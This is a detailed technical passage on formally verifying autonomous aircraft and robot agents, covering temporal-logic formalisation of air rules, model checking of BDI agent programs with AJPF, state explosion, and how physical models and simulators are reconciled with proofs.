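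Software that runs on a fixed cycle can express deadlines more simply. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes satellite software with a 128-millisecond cycle, so a formula that requires something "in the next cycle" sets an exact deadline. The paper's template for requirements also has a compulsory timing field, which makes the writer choose between words such as "immediately", "next" and "eventually". An agent could set deadlines in the same way if each of its reasoning cycles took a known time.

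An implication has another weakness, which is that it holds trivially if its condition never arises. VEC123 has a real example. One property requires the agent to enter the emergency-avoid phase after a 500-foot alert, and it covers the approach to landing. But the Executive does not poll the detect-and-avoid sensor during the approach, so no new alert can reach it then. The formula is true for that phase because there is nothing to react to. Engineers can detect this by asking the checker to prove that the condition never occurs:

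□¬(B alert500 ∧ B phase(approach))

If the system works properly, this proof should fail, with a counterexample execution in which the alert arrives. If the proof succeeds, checking the original property tested nothing in that phase.

All these formulas describe the agent's beliefs, but the law applies to the aircraft. One way to narrow this gap is to model the sensor's mistakes. In their technical report, Webster and colleagues did this with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They gave the aircraft a sensor that recognised 95% of objects approaching head-on, and found a probability of about 87% that the aircraft would enter the emergency-avoid state every time it should. This is lower than 95%, presumably because an "always" formula fails if the sensor misses even one object during the flight.

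The most obvious losses of meaning come from vague words. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) turns a safety code for model aircraft into a logic program. The code forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner", and the program treats pilots as careless or reckless if they have violated the rules before. It would therefore miss a pilot's first offence and fail a reformed pilot on every flight. The code also recommends a spotter "when appropriate", but the program records a violation whenever a human-carrying aircraft is present and there is no spotter.

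Mistakes like these are easier to catch if people who know flying can read the property. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. A pilot or a lawyer can then review the English sentence. Someone still has to define "reckless", because the tool cannot supply a meaning for it.

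### Breaking a rule for a good reason

An agent that obeys the head-on formula always turns right, and sometimes that is the wrong choice. Suppose the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left. The two aircraft are facing each other, so its left is the agent's right. If the agent turns right, both will move to the same side, so a sensible pilot would turn left instead.

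In 2011, Webster and colleagues added plans for this situation and changed the sensor unit so that it reported the other aircraft's apparent intention. The improved agent no longer satisfied the original formula, so they replaced it with separate formulas for each case. The one for an intruder that intends to turn right is

□((B approaching ∧ B intention(right)) ⇒ B direction(right))

The agent must turn left if the intruder intends to turn left, but must follow the written rule and turn right if the intruder's intention is unknown. The agent passed all three checks. Webster and colleagues see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, because the rules are open to interpretation and a human pilot would be expected to do the same.

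They are probably right about pilots, but the change affects what the proof shows. The original formula came from the law, and the program had to conform to it. The researchers wrote the new formulas to fit behaviour they had already decided to add. The program can pass the check whether a new formula describes a sound exception or permits a bug. A fixed rule is also useful partly because each pilot can predict what the other will do, whereas the exception depends on a guess. The other pilot might drop a wing only to make a brief correction, then follow the rule and turn right, towards the side the agent has chosen.

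Webster and colleagues suggest that many rules contain an unspoken exception: in situation A do B, unless B seems likely to cause a serious problem. An engineer could write this as one general formula:

□((B situation ∧ ¬B harmful(action)) ⇒ A action)

A general exception for whenever the agent believes there is danger would cover cases nobody had thought of. But an agent that was too quick to believe in danger would be exempt from the rule most of the time and would still pass verification. A list of specific exceptions is better for safety evidence because reviewers can judge each entry, although the list takes more work and will be incomplete.

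Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is another approach. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for self-driving cars, early researchers used it to treat traffic laws as obligations that a driver could sometimes violate with justification. This keeps both the violation and the reason for it visible, rather than redefining compliance to allow the exception.

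Someone must have the authority to approve such exceptions. A human pilot decides during the emergency whether to depart from the rules, but an agent's exceptions are programmed before take-off, so whoever approves one is deciding for every future flight. Rule-makers have already settled some conflicts. Luvini and colleagues explain that, under ICAO procedures, a command from the onboard collision-avoidance system takes precedence over a controller's instruction. An engineer can therefore formalise that priority with confidence.

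The Rules of the Air do not cover an intruder that banks left. In 2011, the researchers wrote the exception, the program and the formula themselves, which is acceptable in a feasibility study. They noted that the properties would need to be validated against required standards of behaviour. The manufacturer of a real aircraft would have an incentive to write formulas that its own program satisfies, so the regulator should approve each exception, with advice from experienced pilots.

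### Today's rules and newer formalisations

The 2007 regulations are no longer in force. The UK now applies its own version of the Standardised European Rules of the Air, which the EU adopted in 2012, together with UK regulations from 2015. The US counterpart is Part 91 of the federal aviation regulations. All three sets of rules still require aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. But anyone using the old formulas as evidence would first need to compare them with the current text, especially where a rule has exceptions or numbers.

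Drones also have their own rules. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites EU regulation 2019/947, which emphasises risk assessment for drones that share airspace with crewed aircraft. The paper describes a system that encodes local regulations so that a drone can estimate its compliance, even when its maps are uncertain.

The most detailed recent formalisation is the work of Luvini and colleagues, who believe it is the first to express the duties of controllers and pilots in temporal logic. They built eight families of formulas from five patterns. One pattern handles clearances with the operator W, "weak until":

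¬landed W landingCleared

The aircraft does not land until it has clearance, and never lands if clearance never comes. An ordinary "until" would also require clearance to arrive eventually, so an aircraft that was never cleared and correctly flew away would violate the formula.

Their software applies the formulas to recorded flights. A language model extracts the facts from radio conversations but does not write the formulas. The researchers tested the software on three hours of traffic at a US airport, in which people had found twelve violations, mostly in how pilots repeated instructions back. With the best language model, it found eleven of them and raised three false alarms. It also gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 situations that the researchers constructed by altering real events. The expected verdicts came from the same formulas, so this result shows that the software evaluates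 the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas capture the rules.

A reconstruction of the 2002 Überlingen collision, which killed 71 people, is a better test. One aircraft's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb at 21:34:56, while the crew were descending on a controller's instruction. At 21:35:01, when the five-second limit had passed, the software reported violations, which matched the official investigation's findings.

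Other researchers have asked language models to write the formulas. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used requirements from two aerospace control systems. Much of the same team later studied the satellite software. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on general software requirements.

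| Study | Requirements | Method | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | 112, aerospace | GPT-4o with a plain request | 49 (44%) |
| | | GPT-4o with a structured intermediate step | 99 (88%) |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | 76, satellite | GPT-4o with a plain request | 27 (36%) |
| | | GPT-4o with a data dictionary and templates | 67 (88%) |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026 | 15, general software | Six models, each given two examples | 63% to 83% on the first attempt |

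The language models made some of the same mistakes as people. In the 2025 study, the structured method translated "as soon as possible" as "eventually". In the satellite study, an older translation tool did the same with "immediate". Even with a plain request, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements in the 2025 study. Its mistakes were usually in how it combined them.

Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even when a system broke the requirement. A common cause was a reversed implication. For the taxiing rule, the equivalent mistake would be □(clearance ⇒ taxiing), which an aircraft could satisfy while taxiing without clearance. The checker would report success, as it would for any formula that is too weak.

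GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the six models in the other study from 2025, so current models may well do better. But none of the three studies used air law, which has more exceptions than most software requirements. The satellite team's review of earlier research reports that language models often confuse obligation with permission in legal texts and ignore clauses that begin with "unless", and the left-turn rule has one.

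Human review can be quick if the model's reasoning is easy to inspect. In the 2025 study, experts who could recognise a wrong formula corrected all 13 remaining errors within ten minutes, using a diagram of how the model had interpreted each sentence. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes a similar division of work for drone regulation. The assistant's instructions limit it to helping with preparation and review, and forbid it to claim that anything is approved or certified.

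## Checking the agent's program

A model checker usually examines a model that an engineer has written by hand, so its result applies to the real program only if the model matches it. AJPF avoids this problem by running the agent's own program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that the check is done off-line, so it does not slow the agent in operation. But the check can be very slow.

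### How AJPF explores an agent

The agent's Gwendolen program runs in an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter runs on Java PathFinder (JPF), a modified Java virtual machine developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. A Java virtual machine is the software that executes compiled Java programs. An ordinary one follows a single execution from start to finish, but JPF can save the program's state, follow one possible continuation, then return to the saved state and follow another.

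Slightly simplified, the search works like this:

1. Run the program until it reaches an uncertain input, such as whether the sensor reports an intruder.
2. Save the state and choose one of the possible values.
3. Continue running, and test the property in each new state.
4. If the program ends or returns to a state already examined, go back to the last saved state that has an untried value.
5. If the property fails, stop and print the states that led to the failure. If no untried values remain, report success.

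The uncertain inputs come from the *environment model*, which describes what the agent may receive. Dennis and colleagues list every perception that the agent's program can respond to, then let the checker try all combinations of them. Some combinations could never occur, such as a sensor reporting that an intruder is both present and gone. A pass still applies to the real world if the model includes everything that can happen there. A failure may be a false alarm, so an engineer has to check whether the sequence of inputs is possible.

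Inputs can also be numbers. In one check for the 2014 study, Webster and colleagues set the range of the aircraft's sensor with one line of Java, `Verify.getInt(5096, 6096)`. In an ordinary run, this line returns a random whole number between the two limits, in metres. Under AJPF, it creates 1,001 branches, one for each value. The check therefore covers every whole number of metres between the limits, but not fractional values such as 5,500.5 metres.

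A property that contains "eventually" cannot be checked by testing each state on its own, because the required event might still happen later. AJPF therefore converts the property into a small state machine, called a Büchi automaton, that follows the execution and records whether a required event is still outstanding. For an agent that runs indefinitely, a violation is a loop that the agent could repeat forever without the event happening.

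### How the cases multiply

An agent with two yes-or-no sensors can receive four possible pairs of readings at each step, so three steps have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible input sequences, and ten steps have more than a million. This growth is called *state explosion*, and it is the main limit on model checking.

Merging repeated states can greatly reduce the checker's work. If the agent remembers only its latest readings, it has five possible states: the starting state and one for each pair of readings. The checker tries the four possible inputs from each state, and these 20 steps cover every sequence of any length. But if the agent also numbers its readings, "no intruder, reading 2" and "no intruder, reading 3" are different states, and the checker cannot merge them.

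| Steps | Input sequences | States if the agent remembers only the latest readings | States if it also numbers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 64 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 5 | 41 |

If the agent numbers its readings, the number of states keeps growing as long as the agent runs, so the search never finishes unless the mission ends or the numbering restarts. VEC123's Executive numbers its fuel readings, but it takes only three per flight.

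### The planted error of 2011

In 2011, Webster and colleagues checked the same three Rules of the Air with two tools, SPIN and AJPF. Their simple model for SPIN had four processes: the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. SPIN checked each rule in milliseconds. They then wrote the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and moved the other three parts into its Java environment. AJPF took minutes to hours to check each rule on this version.

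The two times differ partly because the Gwendolen agent was more complex than the SPIN model. The method also contributes, since SPIN works on a compact description of the states, while AJPF has to run a whole Java interpreter to get from one state of the agent to the next.

To find out whether AJPF would catch a typical programming mistake, the researchers removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. They did this in the plan for a moment when an object is approaching and the navigation manager also wants a new heading. In simplified form:

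```
// Correct: avoid the object first
+!decide(objectApproaching, changeHeading) : { B normalFlight } <-
    +!avoidObject;

// With the planted error: pursue both goals
+!decide(objectApproaching, changeHeading) : { B normalFlight } <-
    +!avoidObject,
    +!changeHeading;
```

With the error, the agent still believes an object is approaching when it turns left to navigate, so the head-on formula is false. AJPF reported the violation.

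A test flight would reveal this mistake only if both requests arrived together, whereas the checker tries that combination automatically. Still, the experiment is modest evidence, because the researchers planted a single error and already had a formula that covered it. It shows that AJPF can catch such a mistake, but not how many mistakes of other kinds it would miss.

### The fuel fault of 2014

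The 2014 study provides better evidence, because AJPF found a fault that nobody had planted. Webster and colleagues had already flown VEC123 in a flight simulator when they checked whether the Executive eventually deletes every fuel reading. AJPF ran for 5 minutes and 41 seconds, reached 28 new states, and found that the Executive did not.

The researchers ran the check again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs at every stage. In the state where the property failed, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh, in Shetland, and was waiting at the ramp with a fuel reading still in memory. The researchers first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but those plans deleted their reading correctly. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two. It failed to delete the reading it received at the start of the mission, when the agent was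 planning to taxi.

The researchers fixed the program by adding one step, `-fuel(level,F,N)`, to a plan that runs after the Planner returns a route. They then repeated the check, and AJPF found no errors.

| | Faulty agent | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | No errors |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Returns to a state already examined | 1 | 261 |
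| Times the search went back | 0 | 625 |
| Longest path, in steps | 27 | 37 |
| Peak memory | 107 MB | 70 MB |

The faulty agent took less time because AJPF stops at the first violation, whereas it had to explore every branch before it could pass the repaired agent. In both runs, AJPF needed 11 to 12 seconds for each state it reached, whether new or already examined. There were few states and memory was not a problem, but each state took a lot of computation. The second run executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions.

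The simulated flights had missed the fault because VEC123 always carried enough fuel, so an old reading in memory led to the same decision as a current one. The fault could have mattered if the aircraft had been near Sumburgh without enough fuel to approach and land, because the Executive might have relied on an earlier, higher reading. More simulated flights with enough fuel would not have exposed the fault. AJPF found it because the property was about the agent's memory, so a violation did not have to affect the flight.

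This advantage depends on someone thinking of the right property to check. AJPF would not have reported the leftover reading if nobody had written a formula about it.

### Checking the parts separately

Engineers can limit state explosion by checking each component separately. Two components with 1,000 states each can have up to a million states in combination, but only 2,000 if checked separately. Engineers then usually combine the results using *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each component has a contract that its outputs will meet certain guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions.

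For an aircraft like VEC123, the contracts for avoiding an intruder might be:

- Sensor: intruder in range ⇒ ◇alert
- Executive: alert ⇒ ◇emergency-avoid phase
- Planner: emergency-avoid phase ⇒ ◇route to the right

Each guarantee here is exactly what the next component assumes, so the three combine into one statement:

intruder in range ⇒ ◇route to the right

AJPF can prove only the second contract. Engineers need other evidence for the sensor and the Planner, but the contracts specify what that evidence must establish. They can also expose a mismatch, as when the Planner assumes that it receives the current fuel level but the Executive guarantees only that it sends some fuel level.

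*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, revised in August 2026, gives rules for such combinations, including components with several inputs or outputs. Its main example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store, with a Gwendolen agent deciding which point to visit next. The contract for the rover's localisation component guarantees one estimated position but not that the estimate is correct, so any conclusion drawn from the contracts is about the rover's estimated position. The contracts also use "eventually", so the combined result has no deadline.

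Some components are too large for a model checker even on their own. In earlier work on an inspection rover, several of the same researchers could not model check the planner on grids larger than four by four squares. They switched to Event-B, a method based on mathematical proof, and established the properties for grids of any size, but they had to verify a simplified version of the planner instead of the original model.

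### Using a faster checker

Another option is to translate the agent's program into the language of a faster checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reviews several attempts. An early one translated programs from AgentSpeak, a BDI language, for SPIN, and a later one translated programs from GOAL, another BDI language, for the probabilistic checkers PRISM and Storm. According to the review, AJPF explores the whole state space again for every property. If each of VEC123's twenty-three properties took as long as the repaired fuel check, the full set would take almost two days.

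The potential gain in speed is large. *TraceFix* (2026) used TLC, a standard checker for the specification language TLA+, on protocols that coordinate several software agents. The largest protocol had 7.7 million distinct states. Every check finished within a minute, and the median took less than a second. In 2012, AJPF took almost two hours to find 365 states. The comparison favors TLC, because its states are short lists of values, while each of AJPF's includes the memory of a running Java program. A new computer would also run AJPF faster. But each additional independent yes-or-no input can double the number of combinations, so a computer ten times as fast would allow only about three more inputs in the same time.

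When engineers translate the program into a model for a faster tool, they also have to show that the translator preserves the program's behaviour, which is the problem AJPF was meant to solve. As a compromise, Dennis, Fisher and Webster modified AJPF in 2015 to export its own model to SPIN or PRISM. AJPF still has to run every path to build the model, but the faster tool can then check many properties on it.

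### Calculating probabilities

AJPF can show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. PRISM can calculate the likelihood if engineers supply probabilities for the uncertain events. In 2011, for example, Webster and colleagues used it to model a sensor that sometimes missed approaching aircraft.

In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018), Izzo, Qu and Veres made PRISM the main checker for a BDI agent. They considered that AJPF needed too much computation to build its model, so they designed a simpler agent language that a program could translate into a PRISM model. In their language, goals are a kind of belief, and the agent can handle several events and carry out several actions in one reasoning cycle, so the model does not have to record which event the agent chose to handle first.

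Their test case was an unmanned vessel that searches an area of sea for mines. The agent had ten plans, and the researchers wrote two versions of it. In the first, no two plans had the same trigger, so only chance affected what happened next. PRISM represents such a system as a *discrete-time Markov chain*, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. In the second version, the agent sometimes had a choice of plans. This requires a *Markov decision process*, which represents choices as well as chance.

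| | Markov chain | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| States | 157,072 | 270,268 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to answer one question | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps | 0.639 | 0.636 |

The question in PRISM's notation was `Pmin=? [F<=100 mission_complete=1]`, where `F<=100` means "at some point within 100 steps". The model uses two steps for each of the agent's reasoning cycles, one to update its beliefs and one to advance its plans. For the decision process, the answer is the probability of completing the mission within 100 steps if the agent makes the least favourable choices. PRISM builds the model once, so each further question takes about two seconds on the researchers' laptop. Izzo and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent could also use PRISM during a mission to compare different plans' chances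 of success.

With a probability of 0.64, the remaining 36% includes missions that the human operators call off, so it is not the agent's error rate. When the sea is too rough, the vessel waits for instructions, and in the model the operators then have a 40% chance of calling off the mission. The result also depends on numbers that the researchers chose for the example, including a 50% chance of rough seas. For an aircraft, engineers would need to measure such probabilities before anyone could rely on the result.

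### NASA's ICAROUS software

Model checking can also help with aircraft software that has no BDI agent. ICAROUS is NASA's prototype decision-making software for unmanned aircraft. Its Cognition component chooses between *handlers* for tasks such as taking off, following the flight plan and landing. Each handler has a triggering condition and a priority, so it resembles an agent plan. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz investigated a known fault in which the flight plan handler did not start after take-off. The developers had worked around the fault with code that started the handler manually.

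ICAROUS is written in C++ and runs with a simulator in Python, so AJPF cannot check it. Humphrey and Muñoz wrote a SPIN model by hand, covering Cognition, the guidance component, and the simulator. They kept the model's names and structure close to the code so that people could compare the two. Each repair revealed another fault, and they went through four versions.

| Version | What they found | What they changed |
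|---|---|---|
| 1 | After take-off, no trigger ever became true, and the model ran in a loop | Set the mission's state to "flight" when take-off ends |
| 2 | The flight-plan handler kept restarting and sent the plan each time | Send the plan once and keep the handler active |
| 3 | The landing handler interrupted the flight-plan handler, which skipped its closing steps | Run the closing steps before marking the handler as done |
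| 4 | All the desired properties held | |

Humphrey and Muñoz then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code and removed the workaround. This version passed 43 of the development team's 44 integration tests. The remaining test involved the Traffic Monitor, a component missing from the model. The model was accurate enough to explain the original fault, but checking it did not cover interactions with the Traffic Monitor.

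State explosion was a problem here too, even with only six waypoints and almost no uncertainty except how many steps each leg and the landing would take. SPIN could verify that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in the right order, but it could not finish the check when the formula included all six, even with much more memory. Checking time can grow exponentially with the number of temporal operators in the formula.

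### What a pass depends on

For an agent checked with AJPF, a pass is only as good as the environment model. If the model never supplies an input, the checker never tests the agent's response to it. Safe-ROS, the 2025 safety system for a nuclear-inspection robot, shows how easily this can happen. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped:

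□(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped)

The environment model printed in the paper randomly gives or withholds the agent's belief `stopped`, but it never supplies `too_close`. With that model alone, the formula would hold trivially, even if the agent had no plan for stopping. The complete code may supply both beliefs, and the robot stopped when the researchers put obstacles in its way, but a reviewer should still ask to see an execution in which `too_close` occurs.

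The agent also has to work with the software around it. On this robot, a separate program passes navigation commands to the wheels and replaces them with zero speed when the agent requests a stop. AJPF does not check that program. Benjumea and colleagues modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that a stop request always overrides the navigation commands. The real program is in Python, so this proof again depends on the model matching the code.

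The check also depends on the Gwendolen interpreter. The interpreter runs during the check, so AJPF can detect some of its faults through their effect on the agent. But AJPF also uses the language's own rules to determine whether the agent believes something. If the interpreter applied those rules wrongly, the agent could make a bad decision and AJPF could repeat the mistake when checking the property.

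AJPF and JPF could have faults of their own. An engineer can replay a reported violation to see whether it is real, but when the program passes there is nothing to replay, so a fault that made the checker skip a branch could go unnoticed. For this reason, Webster and colleagues say that AJPF would need a rigorous assessment, called tool qualification, before a regulator could accept its results.

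Even a faultless check is limited to the properties AJPF can express. As of late 2025, AJPF had no operator for "in the next step" and could not express explicit timing or probabilities. The inspection robot's safety requirement is that it must stop *immediately*, but Benjumea and colleagues verified only that it eventually believes it has stopped. They suggested extracting the agent's code and checking it with a real-time tool, as other researchers had done for platoons of vehicles, but left this for future work.

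## Testing the agent's beliefs against physical flight

A proof about the agent's program covers its decisions, not what then happens to the aircraft. The central requirement in *Verifying autonomous systems* is limited in this way:

□(B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ)

The requirement forbids the agent to intend anything it believes will lead to harm, but that belief may be wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit because nobody can model the world exactly and people judge one another by a similar standard.

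### Knowing and unknowing danger

If an aircraft turns right and hits another aircraft, the agent may have believed the sky was clear because the sensor missed the other aircraft, or it may have believed there was traffic on the right and turned anyway. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call an agent with mistaken beliefs "innocent". They suggest that the public may regard deliberate danger as more serious, and argue that few safeguards could protect people from a vindictive robot. The distinction also helps investigators find the fault. If the agent believed there was traffic, its program needs repair; otherwise, the fault is probably in the sensor or in the software that translates readings into beliefs.

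An innocent mistake harms passengers as much as a deliberate one. The comparison with people also favours the agent less than it first appears, because nobody would call a pilot competent who sincerely believed the sky was clear but never looked out of the window. The manufacturer chose the sensor and wrote the software that translates its data for the agent, so it can be at fault for the agent's false beliefs even when a proof shows that the agent's program is not.

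The group replies that checking the accuracy of beliefs is a separate task, which needs other methods, and that engineers can combine the two results. In one example, a robot searches rubble for survivors. The group used AJPF to show that the robot believes it can leave an area only if it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot could miss a buried survivor and still satisfy this property. If engineers separately show that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors carry out commands, they can conclude that either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

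The satellite work used the same pattern. Control engineers can prove mathematically that a path-planning method returns the satellite to its path:

A go_to_path ⇒ ◇on_path

AJPF can use this statement as an assumption but does not check it. The group assumed that planning would bring the satellite back to its path and that a maintenance procedure would keep it there, as far as the agent could tell. AJPF then showed that the agent would eventually believe the satellite was on the path and never stop believing it.

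The reply is sound, but the second task is harder. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that it is unclear how to verify that a system's internal picture of its environment matches the real one. They add that engineers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about.

### The 500-foot experiment

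Webster and colleagues attempted part of the second task in 2012, using the rule that an aircraft must not fly within 500 feet of another. They started from VEC123's simulated encounter, in which the aircraft meets a single intruder head-on, turns right and later turns back. Both aircraft stay at a constant altitude, and the intruder never reacts. The placeholder sensor detects the intruder when it is 20,000 feet (6,096 metres) away.

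The researchers recorded the aircraft's headings before, between and after the two turns. They used these to write a simple physical model in Java, with headings, speeds and positions, for AJPF to use as the agent's environment. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoidance. They checked the property □¬B separationUnsafe, the numerical version of the rule.

In this model, the belief `separationUnsafe` appears exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so it cannot be wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent's decision keeps the two aircraft apart, not whether a real sensor would measure the distance correctly. The researchers weakened the sensor only by shortening its range.

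AJPF first checked a single flight with the sensor at full range. With no uncertain input, there was only one execution to explore, so the check looks much like an ordinary test. Webster and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the checker offers more because it examines the property at every step and can report the path to any violation. They then varied the range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases.

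The flight simulator gave a less comfortable result for the same encounter at full range.

| Source | Minimum separation | Excess over the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | – |
| Checker's model, instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Checker's model, turning at 0.83° per second | 929 feet | 109 feet |

In the first version of the model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6° instantly. At the simulator's turn rate of 0.83° per second, this change takes about 13 seconds, during which the aircraft moves less far to the side than it would after an instant turn. Adding the turn rate to the model removed about two-thirds of the discrepancy. The researchers suggest that part of the rest comes from the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn, which they left out because of limits on the project. When they repeated the check with the improved model, the property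 still held at every range.

### An error on the unsafe side

The improved model still puts the aircraft 109 feet further apart than the simulator does. For a rule about minimum distance, overestimating the separation is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a flight could pass the check in the model but fail it in the simulator. For example, a flight that passes with 550 feet in the model might have only about 440 in the simulator.

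At full range the error does not change the verdict, since the simulator's 820 feet is well above the required 500. The margin shrinks as the range gets shorter. Before the correction, the model gave 1,129 feet at full range and 944 feet at the shortest range, both about 5.6% of the sensor's range, as the geometry predicts for an aircraft that turns at once and then flies straight. Webster and colleagues compared the model with the simulator only at full range. If the slower turn reduces the distance by the same amount at every range, the simulator would give roughly 635 feet at the shortest range they checked, so their conclusion probably holds there too. Under the same assumption, however, a 13,000-foot sensor would give about 530 feet in the improved model and about 425 in the simulator, so the agent would pass the check but break the 500-foot rule.

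Engineers could allow for the error by requiring, say, 650 feet in the model. But the figure of 109 feet comes from one encounter, and the error might be larger at other speeds or angles. The simulator is also only a model, and no real aircraft flew the manoeuvre, so nobody knows how accurate the figure of 820 feet is.

### Models that enclose the real behaviour

A newer method is designed to err on the safe side. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build models that predict a set of possible behaviours instead of a single one. For the avoidance turn, such a model might predict a separation of between 780 and 960 feet, and the aircraft would pass only if the whole interval were above 500. The condition that the model must meet is called *reachset conformance*:

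Y(model, k) ⊇ Y(aircraft, k) for every time step k

Here, Y is the set of all outputs, such as positions, that are possible at step k. If the model's set never touches the unsafe region, the aircraft's set cannot touch it either. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks this as the weakest of three ways a model can match a system. It is still strong enough for checking a minimum-distance rule, because such a rule depends only on where the aircraft could be at each moment.

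Engineers cannot observe everything an aircraft might do. They therefore measure a number of test cases and make the model's sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out, this establishes conformance for the measured samples but does not prove it in general. The benefit is a statistical guarantee. If engineers fit p parameters to n test cases, the expected probability that the model will also contain a new case is at least

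1 − p / (n + 1)

With ten parameters, 99 test cases guarantee 90% and 999 guarantee 99%. The 500-foot experiment compared its model with one simulated encounter.

Lützow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car's brake system. They fitted a model to six test cases, and its predictions also enclosed two cases they had held back. The eight cases included wet and corroded brakes, but all used the same pressure command. They say a practically useful guarantee would require considerably more cases and more varied commands. The guarantee also covers only new cases of the same kind as those measured. For an aircraft, a guarantee based on measurements of head-on encounters would therefore not cover an intruder that crosses from the side.

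They also proved that conforming models of separate components combine into a conforming model of the whole system, even when outputs feed back into inputs. Engineers could therefore calibrate the sensor, the Planner and the flight control system separately, which fits with checking components by contract. The combined guarantee depends on the total number of parameters across all components, so a system with many components needs more test cases to reach the same probability.

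*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) keeps the ordinary simulator and calculates a bound on its error for each state and control input. The bound holds with a stated probability. Engineers could work out how much error could build up over a manoeuvre and add that amount to the required distance, which is safer than relying on the error from a single flight.

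### Why more detail can mean fewer decisions

The 500-foot check covered 1,001 sensor ranges, but the agent made the same two decisions in all of them, first to avoid the intruder and then to resume the cruise. The physical model contained no competing request from the navigation system, so the check could not have caught the error that the researchers planted in 2011, in which the agent tried to avoid an object and change heading for navigation at the same time.

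In a physical model, the positions and speeds of the aircraft determine which alerts arrive and when, so the alerts vary less than in an abstract model, where any alert can arrive at any point. Engineers can recover some of that variety by changing the intruder's starting point, heading and speed, but combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 36 headings and 20 speeds would require 720,720 simulated flights.

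Assumptions can reduce coverage even in an abstract model. In a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis describes a cruise-control agent that receives four yes-or-no facts, including whether the driver is braking or accelerating. With every combination allowed, AJPF needed 4,906 states and about 32 minutes. Assuming that drivers never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe reduced the check to 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

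They then removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated dangerously. The weakened program failed the unrestricted check but passed the restricted one, because the restricted model was based on the assumption that drivers never accelerate dangerously. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a run-time monitor detected that this assumption was false.

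### Combining models of several levels

With several environment models, as Webster and colleagues recommend, engineers could divide the work on the intruder like this:

| Level | What can vary | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | Any combination and order of alerts | The agent always responds to an intruder |
| Simple physics | Sensor range, positions, speeds | The response keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart |
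| Flight simulator | Detailed motion of the aircraft | The simple model's distances are accurate or cautious |
| Flight trials | Real aircraft, sensors and weather | The simulator and the sensor match reality |

The results combine only if each level guarantees what the next one assumes, and timing is a weak point. The abstract proof shows that the agent *eventually* enters the emergency-avoid phase, but the distances in the physical model depend on the aircraft turning promptly. Engineers would also have to prove that the agent responds within a time limit.

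Work on platoons of road vehicles, which Dennis describes in the same paper, shows how to do this rigorously. The researchers used AJPF to check the full agent program with simplified vehicles and no timing, and found that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon unless it believes the leader has agreed. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to check a simplified agent with timed models of the vehicles and their communications. This check showed that whenever a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle ahead of the joining place has already opened a gap. The researchers also proved that such results can be combined into one theorem about the whole system, so together the two results indicate that no vehicle starts to join before there is space.

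Practical projects often use several levels without a theorem connecting them. *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (2026) describes software for switching a planned Mars helicopter between flight modes, a job similar to the Executive's. The team used a simplified, linear model for quick checks and a high-fidelity simulation for end-to-end tests. They also intended to derive a comprehensive set of tests from their design models, but the project ended before they could.

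### Comparing proof, simulation and physical trials

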